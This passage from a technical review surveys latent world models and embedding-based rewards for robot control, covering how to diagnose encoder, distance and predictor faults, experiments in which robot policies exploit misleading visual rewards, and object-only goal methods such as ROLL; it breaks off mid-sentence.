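An encoder trained to ignore a change in appearance may be unable to tell whether a robot has made that change when the task requires it. If the encoder ignores a change T completely, so that e(Tx) = e(x), and the goal image differs from the current view only by T, the latent distance is zero before the robot has done anything. A robot that has to switch on a lamp would register a false positive at the start if its encoder ignored lighting, and one that has to put the red block in the tray could bring the blue one if its encoder ignored color.

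How serious this is depends on which changes the training covers. PhyLatent's invariance loss shifts the whole picture by a small, uniform amount, but a lamp also creates a local bright spot, which the encoder may still represent. Training with stronger and more varied changes would protect against more kinds of lighting but also remove more of the information that such a goal needs.

Of the two methods from 2019, the network trained to recover actions represents what the robot can change, and the context-conditioned VAE uses z_t to represent what changes during an episode. If the training recordings include the robot switching the lamp on and off, both training objectives favor representing the lamp's state, which the VAE would encode in z_t. However, z_t would also include sunlight that changes during an episode, and the action-recovery objective doesn't favor representing an indicator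 light that turns green by itself when the oven is hot, even if a green light is the goal.

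## Whether the fault lies in the encoder, the distance or the prediction

A planner that uses a latent world model can choose a bad plan for three reasons. The encoding may lack the quantity that decides success, such as the puck's position. The encoding may contain that quantity, but the latent distance may give it little weight. Or the predictor may be wrong about the effects of the actions, so the planner measures the distance to the goal from a state those actions won't produce. As with the VAE, missing information calls for a new encoder, and poor weighting calls for a new distance. Wrong predictions call for a better predictor.

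### A test for each fault

A linear probe tests for missing information. The encoding passes if the probe's error on new images is smaller than the task tolerates.

To test the distance, researchers carry out the plan, encode an image of the state the robot actually reaches, and measure how far this encoding is from the goal embedding. They compute this *realised cost* without the predictor. If a failed outcome still has a lower realised cost than a successful one, the fault lies in the encoding or the distance, and they can use a probe to find out which.

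Researchers test the predictor by comparing the realised cost with the *predicted cost*, which the planner computed before acting. If the realised costs rank two plans correctly but the predicted costs rank them in the opposite order, the predictor is at fault.

| Fault | Linear probe | Ranking by realised cost | Ranking by predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding lacks the quantity | Fails | Wrong | Wrong |
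| The distance gives it little weight | Succeeds | Wrong | Wrong |
| The predictor misstates the outcome | Succeeds | Right | Wrong |

The table applies only when there is a single fault. Comparing several plans also requires starting each from exactly the same state, so researchers run these tests in simulators, which they can reset.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, express the same division as an inequality:

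μ · c_real − ε ≤ c_latent ≤ L · c_real + ε.

Here c_real is the true distance between a plan's outcome and the goal, c_latent is the latent distance that the planner computes, and ε is the largest error in the predicted final encoding. The encoder turns each unit of true distance into at least μ and at most L units of latent distance, depending on what differs between the two states. If hand errors add far more latent distance than puck errors of the same size, L is much larger than μ. If two different states share one encoding, μ is zero and the lower bound is useless.

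Suppose μ is 1, L is 4 and ε is 2. A plan that ends 1 cm from the goal then has a latent distance of at most 6, and one that ends 10 cm away has at least 8, so the planner will rank these two correctly. But a plan that ends 6 cm away could have a latent distance as low as 4, and the planner could choose it over the 1 cm plan. A perfect predictor would prevent this error, and so would an encoder with L equal to μ. Wang and colleagues don't measure μ or L for a real model, so the inequality shows where errors come from but not how large they are.

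Their experiments show that probe scores alone can't explain planning success. They compared the original LeWorldModel with three versions trained with additional losses, all on Push-T. Probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², while planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The rank correlation between latent and true costs over random plans was 0.28 for the original and 0.41 to 0.42 for the other three. That correlation alone can't explain planning success either, since two versions with almost the same value succeeded in 64.0% and 92.7% of episodes.

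In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the dot's position contributes to the latent distance in TwoRoom. The directions of the encoding that hold the position contribute less than 1% of the squared distance at the end of a plan, even though they carry most of the information needed for control.

### Two failed decisions on OGBench-Cube

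The two LeWorldModel decisions that Zeng and colleagues replayed in the simulator show different faults. In both, the search had considered a plan that would have worked. The costs are squared distances from the goal embedding after 25 steps.

| Decision | Plan | Result | Predicted cost | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked real outcomes | Original | Failed, cube 10.00 cm from target | Not reported | 207.37 |
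| | Alternative | Succeeded, cube 1.49 cm from target | Not reported | 345.24 |
| Misranked predictions | Original | Failed | 2.87 | 227.16 |
| | Alternative | Succeeded | 55.00 | 81.32 |

In the decision with misranked outcomes, the successful plan was still among the candidates in the tenth and last round of the search. Its realised cost was about two-thirds higher than that of the failed plan, so even a perfect predictor would have favoured the wrong plan. The failed plan also reproduced the scene as a whole less closely, with a distance of 2.026 between the complete physical state and the goal, compared with 0.473 for the successful plan. Without a linear probe on these images, we can't tell whether the encoding lacked the cube's position or the distance gave it too little weight.

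In the other decision, the predictor forecast that the original plan would end almost exactly at the goal embedding. It also underestimated how far from the goal embedding the alternative would end, but by much less.

Zeng and colleagues also estimated how common such errors are. To test the encodings, they compared an image with one that was physically similar and one that was very different. On Cube, LeWorldModel placed the very different image at least as close as the similar one in 45.51% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. To test the predictor, they started several actions from the same state and measured how far apart the predicted outcomes were. In 14.47% of comparisons, the predicted outcomes of two actions with very different results were no farther apart than those of two actions with similar results, although the encodings of the real outcomes had the right order.

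These rates don't show that the encoder causes three times as many planning failures. The encoding test draws images from the whole dataset, while a planner compares outcomes that the robot can reach within 25 steps. The predictor test leaves out every comparison that the encodings already get wrong.

The replays also don't show that the planner would have carried out the better plan if its cost had been right, because CEM executes the average of its elite plans.

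### Executing every candidate plan

Zhang and Li measured both faults in the released JEPA-WM and DINO-WM models on PointMaze, Wall and Push-T, and in JEPA-WM on reach-wall. Each task had 144 episodes.

At the first decision of each episode, they collected four sets of 64 candidate plans: plans from the last round of the planner's search, plans from the first round, recorded action sequences from similar starting states, and simple sequences such as constant or random actions. They then ran each candidate for 30 steps in the simulator from the same starting state.

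The true cost J of a candidate is the distance used in the task's success test, divided by the threshold. PointMaze has a threshold of 0.5 units, so a ball that stops 1 unit from its goal has a cost of 2, and any cost below 1 is a success. To summarise how well the latent distance chooses, Zhang and Li define the *normalised regret*:

NR = Σ (J_top − J_best) / Σ (J_mean − J_best).

J_top is the true cost of the candidate with the lowest latent distance, J_best is the lowest true cost in the set, and J_mean is the average true cost. Both sums run over all episodes. Suppose four candidates have true costs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5, which average 1.5. If the second candidate has the lowest latent distance, the regret for that episode is (1 − 0.5)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. Always choosing the best candidate gives 0, and choosing at random gives 1 on average.

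To bypass the predictor, they scored the same candidates by their realised costs. As a control, they scored the real outcomes against the goal of the previous episode. The table gives results for the last round of a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates each).

| Task | Model | Predicted cost | Realised cost | Realised cost, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
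| | DINO-WM | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.33 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| | DINO-WM | 0.57 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| | DINO-WM | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.01 |
| Reach-wall | JEPA-WM | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Bypassing the predictor removes about nine-tenths of JEPA-WM's regret on PointMaze, so most of the fault lies in the prediction. On Push-T it removes less than a tenth. The planner would still choose poorly there with a perfect predictor, so the encoder or the distance must be at fault.

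Part of the improvement on PointMaze may come from the position readings that these models encode along with the image. The ball is the agent's own body in this task, so bypassing the predictor probably bases the score on the ball's true position as well as a real image of it.

The score works better when the candidate plans vary more. On PointMaze and Push-T, its normalised regret is between 0.31 and 0.39 in the first round of the search. By the last round, the search has discarded the plans with clearly worse scores, and the score is less reliable for ranking the similar plans that remain.

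Reach-wall doesn't fit this pattern. In the last round, JEPA-WM's choice is hardly better than a random one, and using the wrong goal makes little difference. When JEPA-WM chooses among the recorded action sequences, its normalised regret is 1.99, much worse than random. In 26% of episodes, some of those sequences succeed, but the score never ranks a successful one first.

The diagnosis can also depend on which plans the researchers compare. In a separate test on Push-T, Zhang and Li used 32 scripted candidate plans per starting state and measured the true cost by how much of the target area the block covered. The predicted cost identified the best candidate only 2.4% of the time, below the 5.8% expected from guessing, while the realised cost did so 20.7% of the time. The predictor therefore made the choice of plan considerably worse in this test, although it had seemed almost harmless on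 the same task before. Because the candidates and the definition of true cost both changed, the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

### How planning succeeds with an unreliable score

A planner can do well even when its score often ranks the wrong candidate first. Zhang and Li varied the size of the search and ran the planner with and without replanning. In the runs without replanning, they also executed all the candidates from the last round. The table shows JEPA-WM's results as percentages of episodes. The small search is the one described above, and the large search uses the released setting of 30 rounds with 300 candidates each.

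| Task | Search | Replanning | Single plan | At least one final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| | Large | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | Small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| | Large | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | Small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
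| | Large | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

A single plan can fail because the search found no successful candidate, because a failing candidate scored better than the successful ones, or because the average of the elites failed even though the top-scored candidate would have succeeded. After a small search on PointMaze, the main problem was choosing among the candidates. The search found a successful candidate in 130 episodes, but a successful candidate ranked first in only 81. On Push-T and Wall, the small search usually found no successful candidate.

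After the large search, the top-scored candidate does about as well as a random one, but the score is still useful for guiding the search. On Push-T, the larger search, guided only by the score, raised the success rate of a random final candidate from 1.8% to 66.7%. CEM searches around the average of its elites, so one misjudged plan probably matters less than it would if the planner had to pick a single plan.

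Replanning also helps, in a pattern that fits the diagnosis. A new image can correct a wrong prediction, but not a distance that misjudges real outcomes. With the large search, replanning added 13.9 percentage points on both PointMaze and Wall, but only 0.7 on Push-T. The pattern is weaker for DINO-WM, where it added 10.4 points on PointMaze, 8.3 on Wall and 7.0 on Push-T.

Replanning runs the search six times per episode, so it tries more candidates than a single plan as well as using new pictures. The small search allows a fairer comparison. On Push-T, Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same total number of candidates as replanning, 1,920. The single plan succeeded in 70 of the 144 episodes and replanning in 52, so the new pictures gave no visible benefit. On PointMaze, replanning with 1,920 candidates did better than a single plan with 9,000.

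They also tried to repair the PointMaze score with a network that estimates how many time steps separate two images. On fixed sets of candidates, the average regret fell from 2.636 to 1.332. But the planner did worse with the new score. It solved 33 of 48 episodes with the original score, 28 when the network chose among the final candidates, and 21 when the network guided the whole search. In most of the episodes lost by using the network, its plan ended closer to the goal when the distance included the ball's velocity, but no closer in position, and the success test checks only position.

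### Whether the hand's position is missing

Hara and Suzuki make the strongest case that encoders lack information. They fitted a linear probe to images of their stacking task and tested it on 5,000 images that the world model had not trained on. The median error in the hand's position was 3.15 cm for LeWorldModel, 3.10 cm for a small DINOv2 encoder, 2.10 cm for a larger one and 4.02 cm for V-JEPA 2. All four errors exceed the task's 2 cm tolerance for the hand. Hara and Suzuki conclude that such an encoding can't separate successful candidates from failed ones.

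Other probes from 2026 gave better results. The Meta-World probe located objects to within the success threshold. In TwoRoom, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) recovered the dot's position with an average error of 1.72 units, in an arena where points can be over 150 units apart. Much of the disagreement arises because the probes measured different things.

Hara and Suzuki's own results differ between the hand and the cubes, even though the encodings are the same.

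| Quantity in the stacking task | Median error with LeWorldModel | Error of a constant guess | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 3.15 cm | 8.93 cm | 2 cm |
| Cube being carried | 1.82 cm | 7.56 cm | 4 cm |
| Cube at the base | 0.96 cm | 6.96 cm | 4 cm |

Both cubes are within tolerance. On Push-T, Hara and Suzuki read the block's position from LeWorldModel to within 10.8 units, while the success test allows a combined error of 20 units for the pusher and block. The evidence for missing information therefore mostly concerns the hand in one task.

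The way researchers report accuracy explains more of the gap. An R² close to 1 can correspond to an error of 3 cm, even though it sounds more accurate. If a hand's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.98 means a typical error of 1.4 cm, and an R² of 0.90 means 3.2 cm. By the same rough conversion, the hand readout from LeWorldModel would have an R² of about 0.88, which many researchers would call good.

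The verdict also depends heavily on the tolerance. Hara and Suzuki chose 2 cm because, at 4 cm, too many trials already counted as successes at the start. At 4 cm, LeWorldModel and both DINOv2 encoders would have passed the probe test, and V-JEPA 2 would have missed by less than a millimetre. When they rescored LeWorldModel's saved end states with different hand tolerances, success rose from 0.7% at 1 cm to 30.1% at 2 cm, 48.3% at 3 cm and 58.7% at 4 cm.

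A poor linear readout is also weaker evidence of a fault in the encoder than it seems. If an arm can turn through a full circle and the encoding stores its angle as a point on a circle, a linear regression will recover the angle with large errors, but a small turn will still change the latent distance by the same amount wherever the arm is. The planner compares two encodings, so if the probe misplaces the hand by 3 cm in the same direction in both the outcome and the goal image, the difference between the two hand positions is still right.

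Being able to read the hand's position accurately from the encodings doesn't guarantee success. With LeWorldModel, the median hand error in the final predicted encodings, which the planner scores, was 1.47 cm, and the error exceeded 2 cm in about a quarter of cases. When Hara and Suzuki trained a V-JEPA 2 world model to preserve the hand's position, the error in its predicted encodings fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but planning success also fell, from 29.5% to 24.4%.

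Their results support only the claim that some encoders represent the hand too coarsely for a task with a strict hand tolerance. They don't explain why a robot would copy the arm pose and leave the object behind, because the object's position can usually be read from the embedding to within its tolerance. The distance is the more likely cause of that failure.

### When several faults occur together

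Sakib and colleagues found faults in both the distance and the prediction of the same planner. They trained a new scoring function on the DINOv2 features the released planner already used. It measures how far the hand is from the object before contact, and how far the object is from its goal afterwards. With exact predictions from the simulator, average success on the six Meta-World object tasks rose from 0% to 68%. The features therefore contained enough information for many of these tasks, but the original distance did not use it. When the learned predictor replaced the simulator, success fell back to nearly zero, which they attribute to predictions too coarse for the moment of contact.

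A short look-ahead can also hide faults in the encoder, distance or predictor. With the target twenty steps away, the learned model in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 41% for the simulator with true distances. Both planners looked only five steps ahead, which was enough to limit their success, so the similar rates don't show that the model's encoder, distance and predictor all worked well.

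The diagnosis may differ between checkpoints of the same model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, reports a checkpoint whose latent distance reflected the wall: positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as equally distant positions in the same room. In a later checkpoint from that reproduction, Singh found that the planner's squared distance was 4% smaller across the wall than within a room.

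Singh also found that a new distance can work on one checkpoint and fail on another because of the predictor. A network trained on real encodings to estimate the number of steps to a goal made errors 3% larger on predicted encodings from the reproduction's checkpoint than on real ones. With LeWorldModel's released weights, whose predictor was less accurate, the errors were 74% larger. Training the network on both real and predicted encodings reduced that gap to 11%.

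## What happens when a policy is trained hard on a misleading visual reward

An error in a latent distance does harm when it affects states that the optimiser reaches, whether in a planner's search or in policy training. A distance that is right for nearly every state can therefore still lead to failure. Errors in every state can be harmless if they leave the ranking of states unchanged, as can happen with pixel distances when brightness changes uniformly.

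Suppose that accurate costs range from 20 to 100, but one in every 1,000 plans is a failing plan that mistakenly gets a cost of 5. Someone who checks 100 random plans has a 90% chance of finding no errors. A planner that scores 3,000 random plans will encounter about three of these errors and rank them above every accurately scored plan.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* argues that the latent cost in LeWorldModel's planner does nothing to keep the search close to the training data. A low predicted cost is therefore weak evidence that the robot will reach the physical goal. In a Push-T example, the demonstrator's actions had a latent cost of 4.75. CEM found a plan with a cost of 4.40, but its largest action was 2.32 times the demonstrator's largest. The example doesn't show where the block ended up, so the plan may have been another way to succeed.

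The paper's planning results are more informative. Its planner starts from actions suggested by a network trained on demonstrations, refines them by gradient descent, and clips them to the permitted range. With LeWorldModel's latent cost as its only objective, this planner solved 91.0% of episodes across four tasks, compared with 77.0% for CEM. On OGBench-Cube, success rose from 62% to 94%. Adding a second cost, based on a readout of the physical state, raised the average to 96.5%. The same latent cost worked much better when the search started near demonstrated behaviour, which fits the argument. But the search method also changed, and the suggested actions alone may have been good enough to solve many episodes. Wider search greatly improved Push-T success in Zhang and Li's tests, so it isn't always harmful.

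A planner starts afresh in every episode, whereas a policy trained on a misleading reward can learn to repeat the same failure.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test of policy training. The test used two learned reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. Both receive eight frames of an episode and a written instruction, and score how well the robot did. Neither compares the camera view with a goal image, so the results apply to goal embeddings only by analogy.

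A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the drawer above it was partly open. In a *wrong-object failure*, the robot failed the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 episodes each. As a control, they ran the same training with a ground-truth reward, the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

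| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer led to 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the ground-truth reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. All five Robometer runs showed the increase. With three more runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 points. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have concluded that the training was working.

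Further checks ruled out some other explanations. The Robometer and ground-truth policies had moved about equally far from the initial policy. The result also held at thresholds from 5 to 40 mm, not only at the original 20 mm. On a real Franka arm, with no further training and 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials for the initial policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after ground-truth training.

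### Why success and failure rose together

In the initial policy's episodes, Robometer scored a random success above a random wrong-object failure 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. It had seemed accurate because the figure for all failures was 85%, but in 352 of those 424 failures the robot achieved little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a penalty for departing from the initial one. That policy gives each possible episode τ a probability of

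π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the initial policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should replace the low-scoring failures. Wrong-object failures don't have to outscore successes. Reweighting the initial policy's episodes in this way predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over all eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2.

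The same reasoning correctly predicted, before training, what would happen on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. Stacks of the right cube and stacks of the wrong cube compete in this task, so their scores have to be compared directly. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in the favoured position, and eliminated them when the cubes were swapped.

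Under stronger optimisation, the outcome with the highest scores becomes the most common, and success can fall. Luo and colleagues showed this on the drawer task by freezing a policy and training only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into actions. Over five runs with 224 test episodes, Robometer training cut successes from 43 to 15 and raised wrong-object failures from 41 to 187. A selector trained on the ground-truth reward reached 173 successes, so choices that led to success were available. In these runs, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only about 20% of the time.

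The researchers largely removed the problem in simulation by changing the frames Robometer scores. After each episode, they put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, re-rendered the frames and scored those instead. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures then rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1 points. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back didn't help. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved more than 1 mm didn't help either, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

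With a goal embedding, the corresponding failure is that the policy copies the arm pose in the goal image without achieving the intended outcome. If the arm dominates the latent distance, an episode that ends this way probably scores well above the policy's average, so training should make it more common. The size of the effect may be quite different from Robometer's, though, because a goal image shows which drawer should be open, whereas Robometer has to infer this from the instruction. Changing the drawer named in the instruction did little to correct Robometer's scores.

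### Policies trained on embedding similarity

More direct evidence comes from rewards that measure similarity between pretrained embeddings. Such rewards are still in use. For example, *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes to reward a robot by using its policy's own encoder to compare its view with successful final states.

Luo and colleagues also trained selectors on LIV, which embeds images and text in one space. The reward was the cosine similarity between the final frame and the instruction, so the goal was text rather than an image. The table gives totals for four runs of the stacking task with a blue cube as the distractor.

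| Selector | Successes out of 256 | Wrong-object stacks out of 256 | Average LIV similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81 | 72 | −0.170 |
| Trained on LIV | 16 | 177 | −0.163 |
| Trained on ground truth | 226 | 17 | −0.177 |

The policy that did the task best had the lowest similarity to the instruction. Here, a policy clearly improved its embedding score by failing more often. But the effect depends on the scene. When the distractor was close to the target's own red, wrong stacks did not clearly increase in the same runs. On the drawer task, none of six LIV runs clearly increased either wrong-object failures or success.

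Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, tested a goal-image reward computed with VIP, an encoder trained on videos of people so that distance from the goal image reflects the time left to reach it. A real robot started with a policy learned from ten demonstrations and had 100 episodes to improve it. For comparison, other runs used a reward based on whether the relevant object moved as it does in human videos. Each result after training is an average over three runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

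| Task | Initial policy | After VIP training | After object-motion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

VIP training made the robot worse at all three tasks. In the cloth task, the goal image showed the gripper above two stacked corners. In one run, the robot stopped picking up the first corner, moved its gripper straight to the opposite one and stayed there. Training had produced the copied-pose failure on a real robot. In a microwave episode, the robot missed the handle but pulled back anyway, and VIP still gave it some reward.

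The exact drops are uncertain because results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for the microwave was 32 points). VIP also did better when the policy trained for longer. In simulation, with 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000, it matched a hand-designed reward at opening a cabinet but was still worse at opening a microwave.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on nine simulated tasks. One was RoboCLIP, which compares an embedding of the robot's video with that of a reference. Another rewarded the robot at every step for the similarity between its recent frames and the best-matching part of a demonstration. Agents trained with either one succeeded less often than agents trained with the paper's own method, which uses similarity only to locate the robot's progress along the demonstration and rewards confident advances. All the agents also received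 the true success signal, so the experiment probably understates the harm a similarity reward would do alone. In one pair of cloth-folding episodes, VIP gave the failed episode 82% of the reward it gave the successful one.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a similarity reward can be worse than no extra reward. Agents were trained in three games, with the game's own reward supplemented by one for behaviour that resembled written instructions. In Minigrid, a navigation game, agents scored 24.9 without the similarity reward and 12.4 or 19.4 with it, depending on the reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned similarity rewards even for falling off cliffs. Giving the similarity reward only once, and only above a high threshold, raised the Minigrid scores to 31.2 and 29.7.

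Training on a latent distance can also work well. In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) trained agents to reduce the VAE distance to a goal image. They report an average success rate of about 95% on two classic control tasks and five Meta-World tasks, compared with about 45% for the best competing method. The competing methods included RoboCLIP and a reward based on CLIP similarity to the instruction. GoalLadder's vision-language model repeatedly compares images from the agent's own experience and selects the one closest to completing the task as the goal. The agent pursues a series of improving goals, each of which it has already reached at least once. This probably keeps it from merely matching the arm pose in a distant final image, though the result doesn't isolate that cause.

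### Whether this is reward hacking

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent scores well on a measurable proxy for the real aim but fails at the aim itself. A robot is reward hacking if it holds its gripper over an unfolded cloth because the VIP reward is high there. The term doesn't require the agent to understand what its designer wanted.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a narrower definition, which later work such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts. The proxy must first be reasonable, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy π with

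J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J is the average discounted true reward R. A merely mediocre result doesn't count. Laidlaw and colleagues want to separate hacking from ordinary imperfection, and they reject an earlier definition under which only a rescaled copy of the true reward would be unhackable.

By this test, whether the drawer policies trained on Robometer hacked their reward depends on how much the user minds the wrong drawer being opened. Success rose by 10.2 points, so the policies did not hack their reward if R counts only successes. But wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, so if R penalizes opening the wrong drawer as much as it rewards opening the right one, R fell by 0.7 points and the policies did hack their reward.

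The case against the term is stronger for an agent that is trained from scratch and learns only to copy the arm pose. It never succeeded at the task, so it can't do worse than its base policy. It may also have optimised the reward too little, since an exact match still scores highest and moving the object into place as well would earn more reward. If so, the agent has found the easiest part of a badly weighted goal, or hasn't explored enough to discover that it can move the object. More training might help, as it did for VIP in simulation.

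That defence holds only if the agent can reproduce the picture almost perfectly. In the OGBench-Cube case that Zeng and colleagues replayed, a real success had a higher latent cost than a real failure, and more exploration wouldn't correct that ranking. Some measurements can help distinguish between the explanations.

| Test | Points to a misleading reward | Points to poor exploration |
|---|---|---|
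| Score a known success and the agent's usual failure | The failure scores at least as well | The success scores clearly better |
| Train the same agent on a graded version of the true criterion | It succeeds | It still fails |
| Keep training on the visual reward | Visual reward rises while true success falls | Both stay level, or both eventually rise |

The third test gives the most direct evidence of hacking, provided the proxy was reasonable to begin with. The first two can give conflicting results. If a success scores better but the agent succeeds only with the true criterion, the visual reward probably ranks the final states correctly but gives too little credit for the steps in between. "Misspecified reward" describes that case better than "hacking".

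The LIV stacking runs point to a misleading reward on all three tests. Poor exploration probably does not explain the VIP cloth result, because the initial policy already folded the cloth in 45% of attempts and the object-motion reward improved that policy within the same 100 episodes. Unstable learning could still explain part of the drop, unless the VIP reward rose as success fell.

The object-motion reward led to a clearer case of reward hacking during development. Completing the task ended the episode, so the robot kept moving the objects around to collect more reward instead of finishing. Verghese and Atkeson stopped this by subtracting one from every reward, so each extra step lowered the total.

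The Skew-Fit policy that left the puck behind is harder to classify. An object-only reward did much better on the same hurdle tasks, which suggests that the whole-scene reward, and not just poor exploration, caused the failure. But the policy had no earlier skill at moving the puck around a hurdle, so a fall in true success can't be used to classify it. Classifying it would require knowing whether its latent distance kept shrinking while the puck stayed where it was, and whether a completed push would have scored better.

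## Goals that contain only the object

If the arm outweighs the puck in an image distance, one remedy is to delete the arm from both images before comparing them. In the made-up example, this reduces the squared distance from 800 to 0 for an agent that puts the puck on its target but stops with its arm on the far side of the table. The distance stays at 32 for an agent that copies the arm pose and never touches the puck. The first agent now ranks ahead of the second, which is correct for a user who meant "put the puck here".

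But the program must identify the object's pixels in the goal image and in every view the reward uses. Errors in this step give the agent new ways to earn reward without doing the task.

### Cutting the object out of the picture

Wang and colleagues designed ROLL to avoid the failure they had seen in Skew-Fit, whose policy lined up the robot's arm but left the puck behind. ROLL finds the object by elimination and assumes that the background never changes.

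1. With no objects on the table, the robot moves at random while the camera records 2,000 images. A standard background-subtraction program learns the usual colours of each pixel and marks any pixel that departs from them as foreground. Only the robot moves, so the foreground is the robot.
2. A network trains on these marks as labels and learns to pick out the robot's pixels in any picture.
3. Someone puts the puck on the table. The background program now marks both the robot and the puck, and the network removes the robot, which leaves the puck on a blank image.

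An object-only VAE trains on such cut-outs and then stays fixed. The reward is the negative squared distance between its code for the current cut-out and its code for the goal cut-out. Practice goals come from the same VAE, so the agent never practises reaching an arm pose. The policy still needs the arm's position to choose actions, so it also receives a code of the full camera view from a separate whole-scene VAE. The arm's position therefore affects the policy's actions but not its reward.

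ROLL outperforms Skew-Fit on the physical outcome, since the scores measure the object's true distance from its target. Wang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation because the pandemic had disrupted access to their lab. They tried only the segmentation on real images, and they added a depth camera to cope with shadows and reflections.

ROLL needs no description of the object, but it can't distinguish one object from another. A mug left at the edge of the table would become part of the cut-out, and the VAE wasn't trained on such images. ROLL also relies on some prior knowledge, because the researchers made the robot network more reliable by training it with artificial objects that resembled the ones in the test.

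### When the arm hides the object

A robot pushing a puck often hides it from the camera. The cut-out is then nearly or completely empty, so its code contains little information about where the puck is. ROLL compensates with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier frames. Pucks move smoothly and the arm usually hides them for only a few frames, so their recent positions are a good guide to where they are.

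The LSTM learns this from a *matching loss*. The program takes a recording of T cut-outs, picks one at step t, and deletes half of the object's pixels from it. It then runs the LSTM over the original recording, which gives codes zᵢ, and over the damaged one, which gives codes zᵢ*. Training reduces

L = (1 / (T − t + 1)) · Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖²,

where the sum runs from the damaged frame to the end. To make the codes agree, the LSTM has to infer the missing position from the frames before t. It could also make them agree by giving every image the same code, but a second loss requires its output to stay close to the VAE's own code. The VAE trains with a similar matching loss on single images.

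To test this, Wang and colleagues deleted 85% of the puck's pixels from one frame of a recording. They then found the undamaged frame with the most similar code and measured the distance between the puck's true positions in the two frames.

| Encoder | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Object-only VAE alone | 3.1 cm |
| VAE and LSTM, no matching loss | 2.2 cm |
| VAE and LSTM with matching loss | about 1 cm |

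The corridors in the hurdle tasks are about 6 cm wide, so an error of 3.1 cm is half a corridor.

The researchers also tested ROLL with parts removed on the hurdle task where the arm hides the puck most. Without the matching loss, the policy learned more slowly and its results varied widely between runs. When they removed the LSTM as well, the policy learned very poorly. When they kept both but replaced the object-only VAE with the whole-scene one, the policy didn't learn at all. They report these results only as learning curves, but the last one is good evidence that the LSTM's memory alone doesn't explain ROLL's success. Giving the VAE's matching loss more weight doesn't always help, and it slightly worsened the results on the hurdle task where the arm rarely hides the puck.

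The LSTM can't help when the arm hides the puck in the goal photograph, because a single photograph has no earlier frames. The goal is then an empty picture, and an encoder without memory would treat any view in which the arm covers the puck as a match. Because an object-only goal doesn't include the arm's position, the user can move the arm out of the way before taking the photograph.

### Scoring the robot and the scene separately

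A robot usually knows its own joint angles and shape very precisely. Hu and colleagues used this knowledge in *Know Thyself* to find the robot's pixels without learning to recognise them. Their program places a 3D model of the robot in its current pose and projects it through the calibrated camera, which gives a mask of the robot. The *robot-aware cost* of a plan is

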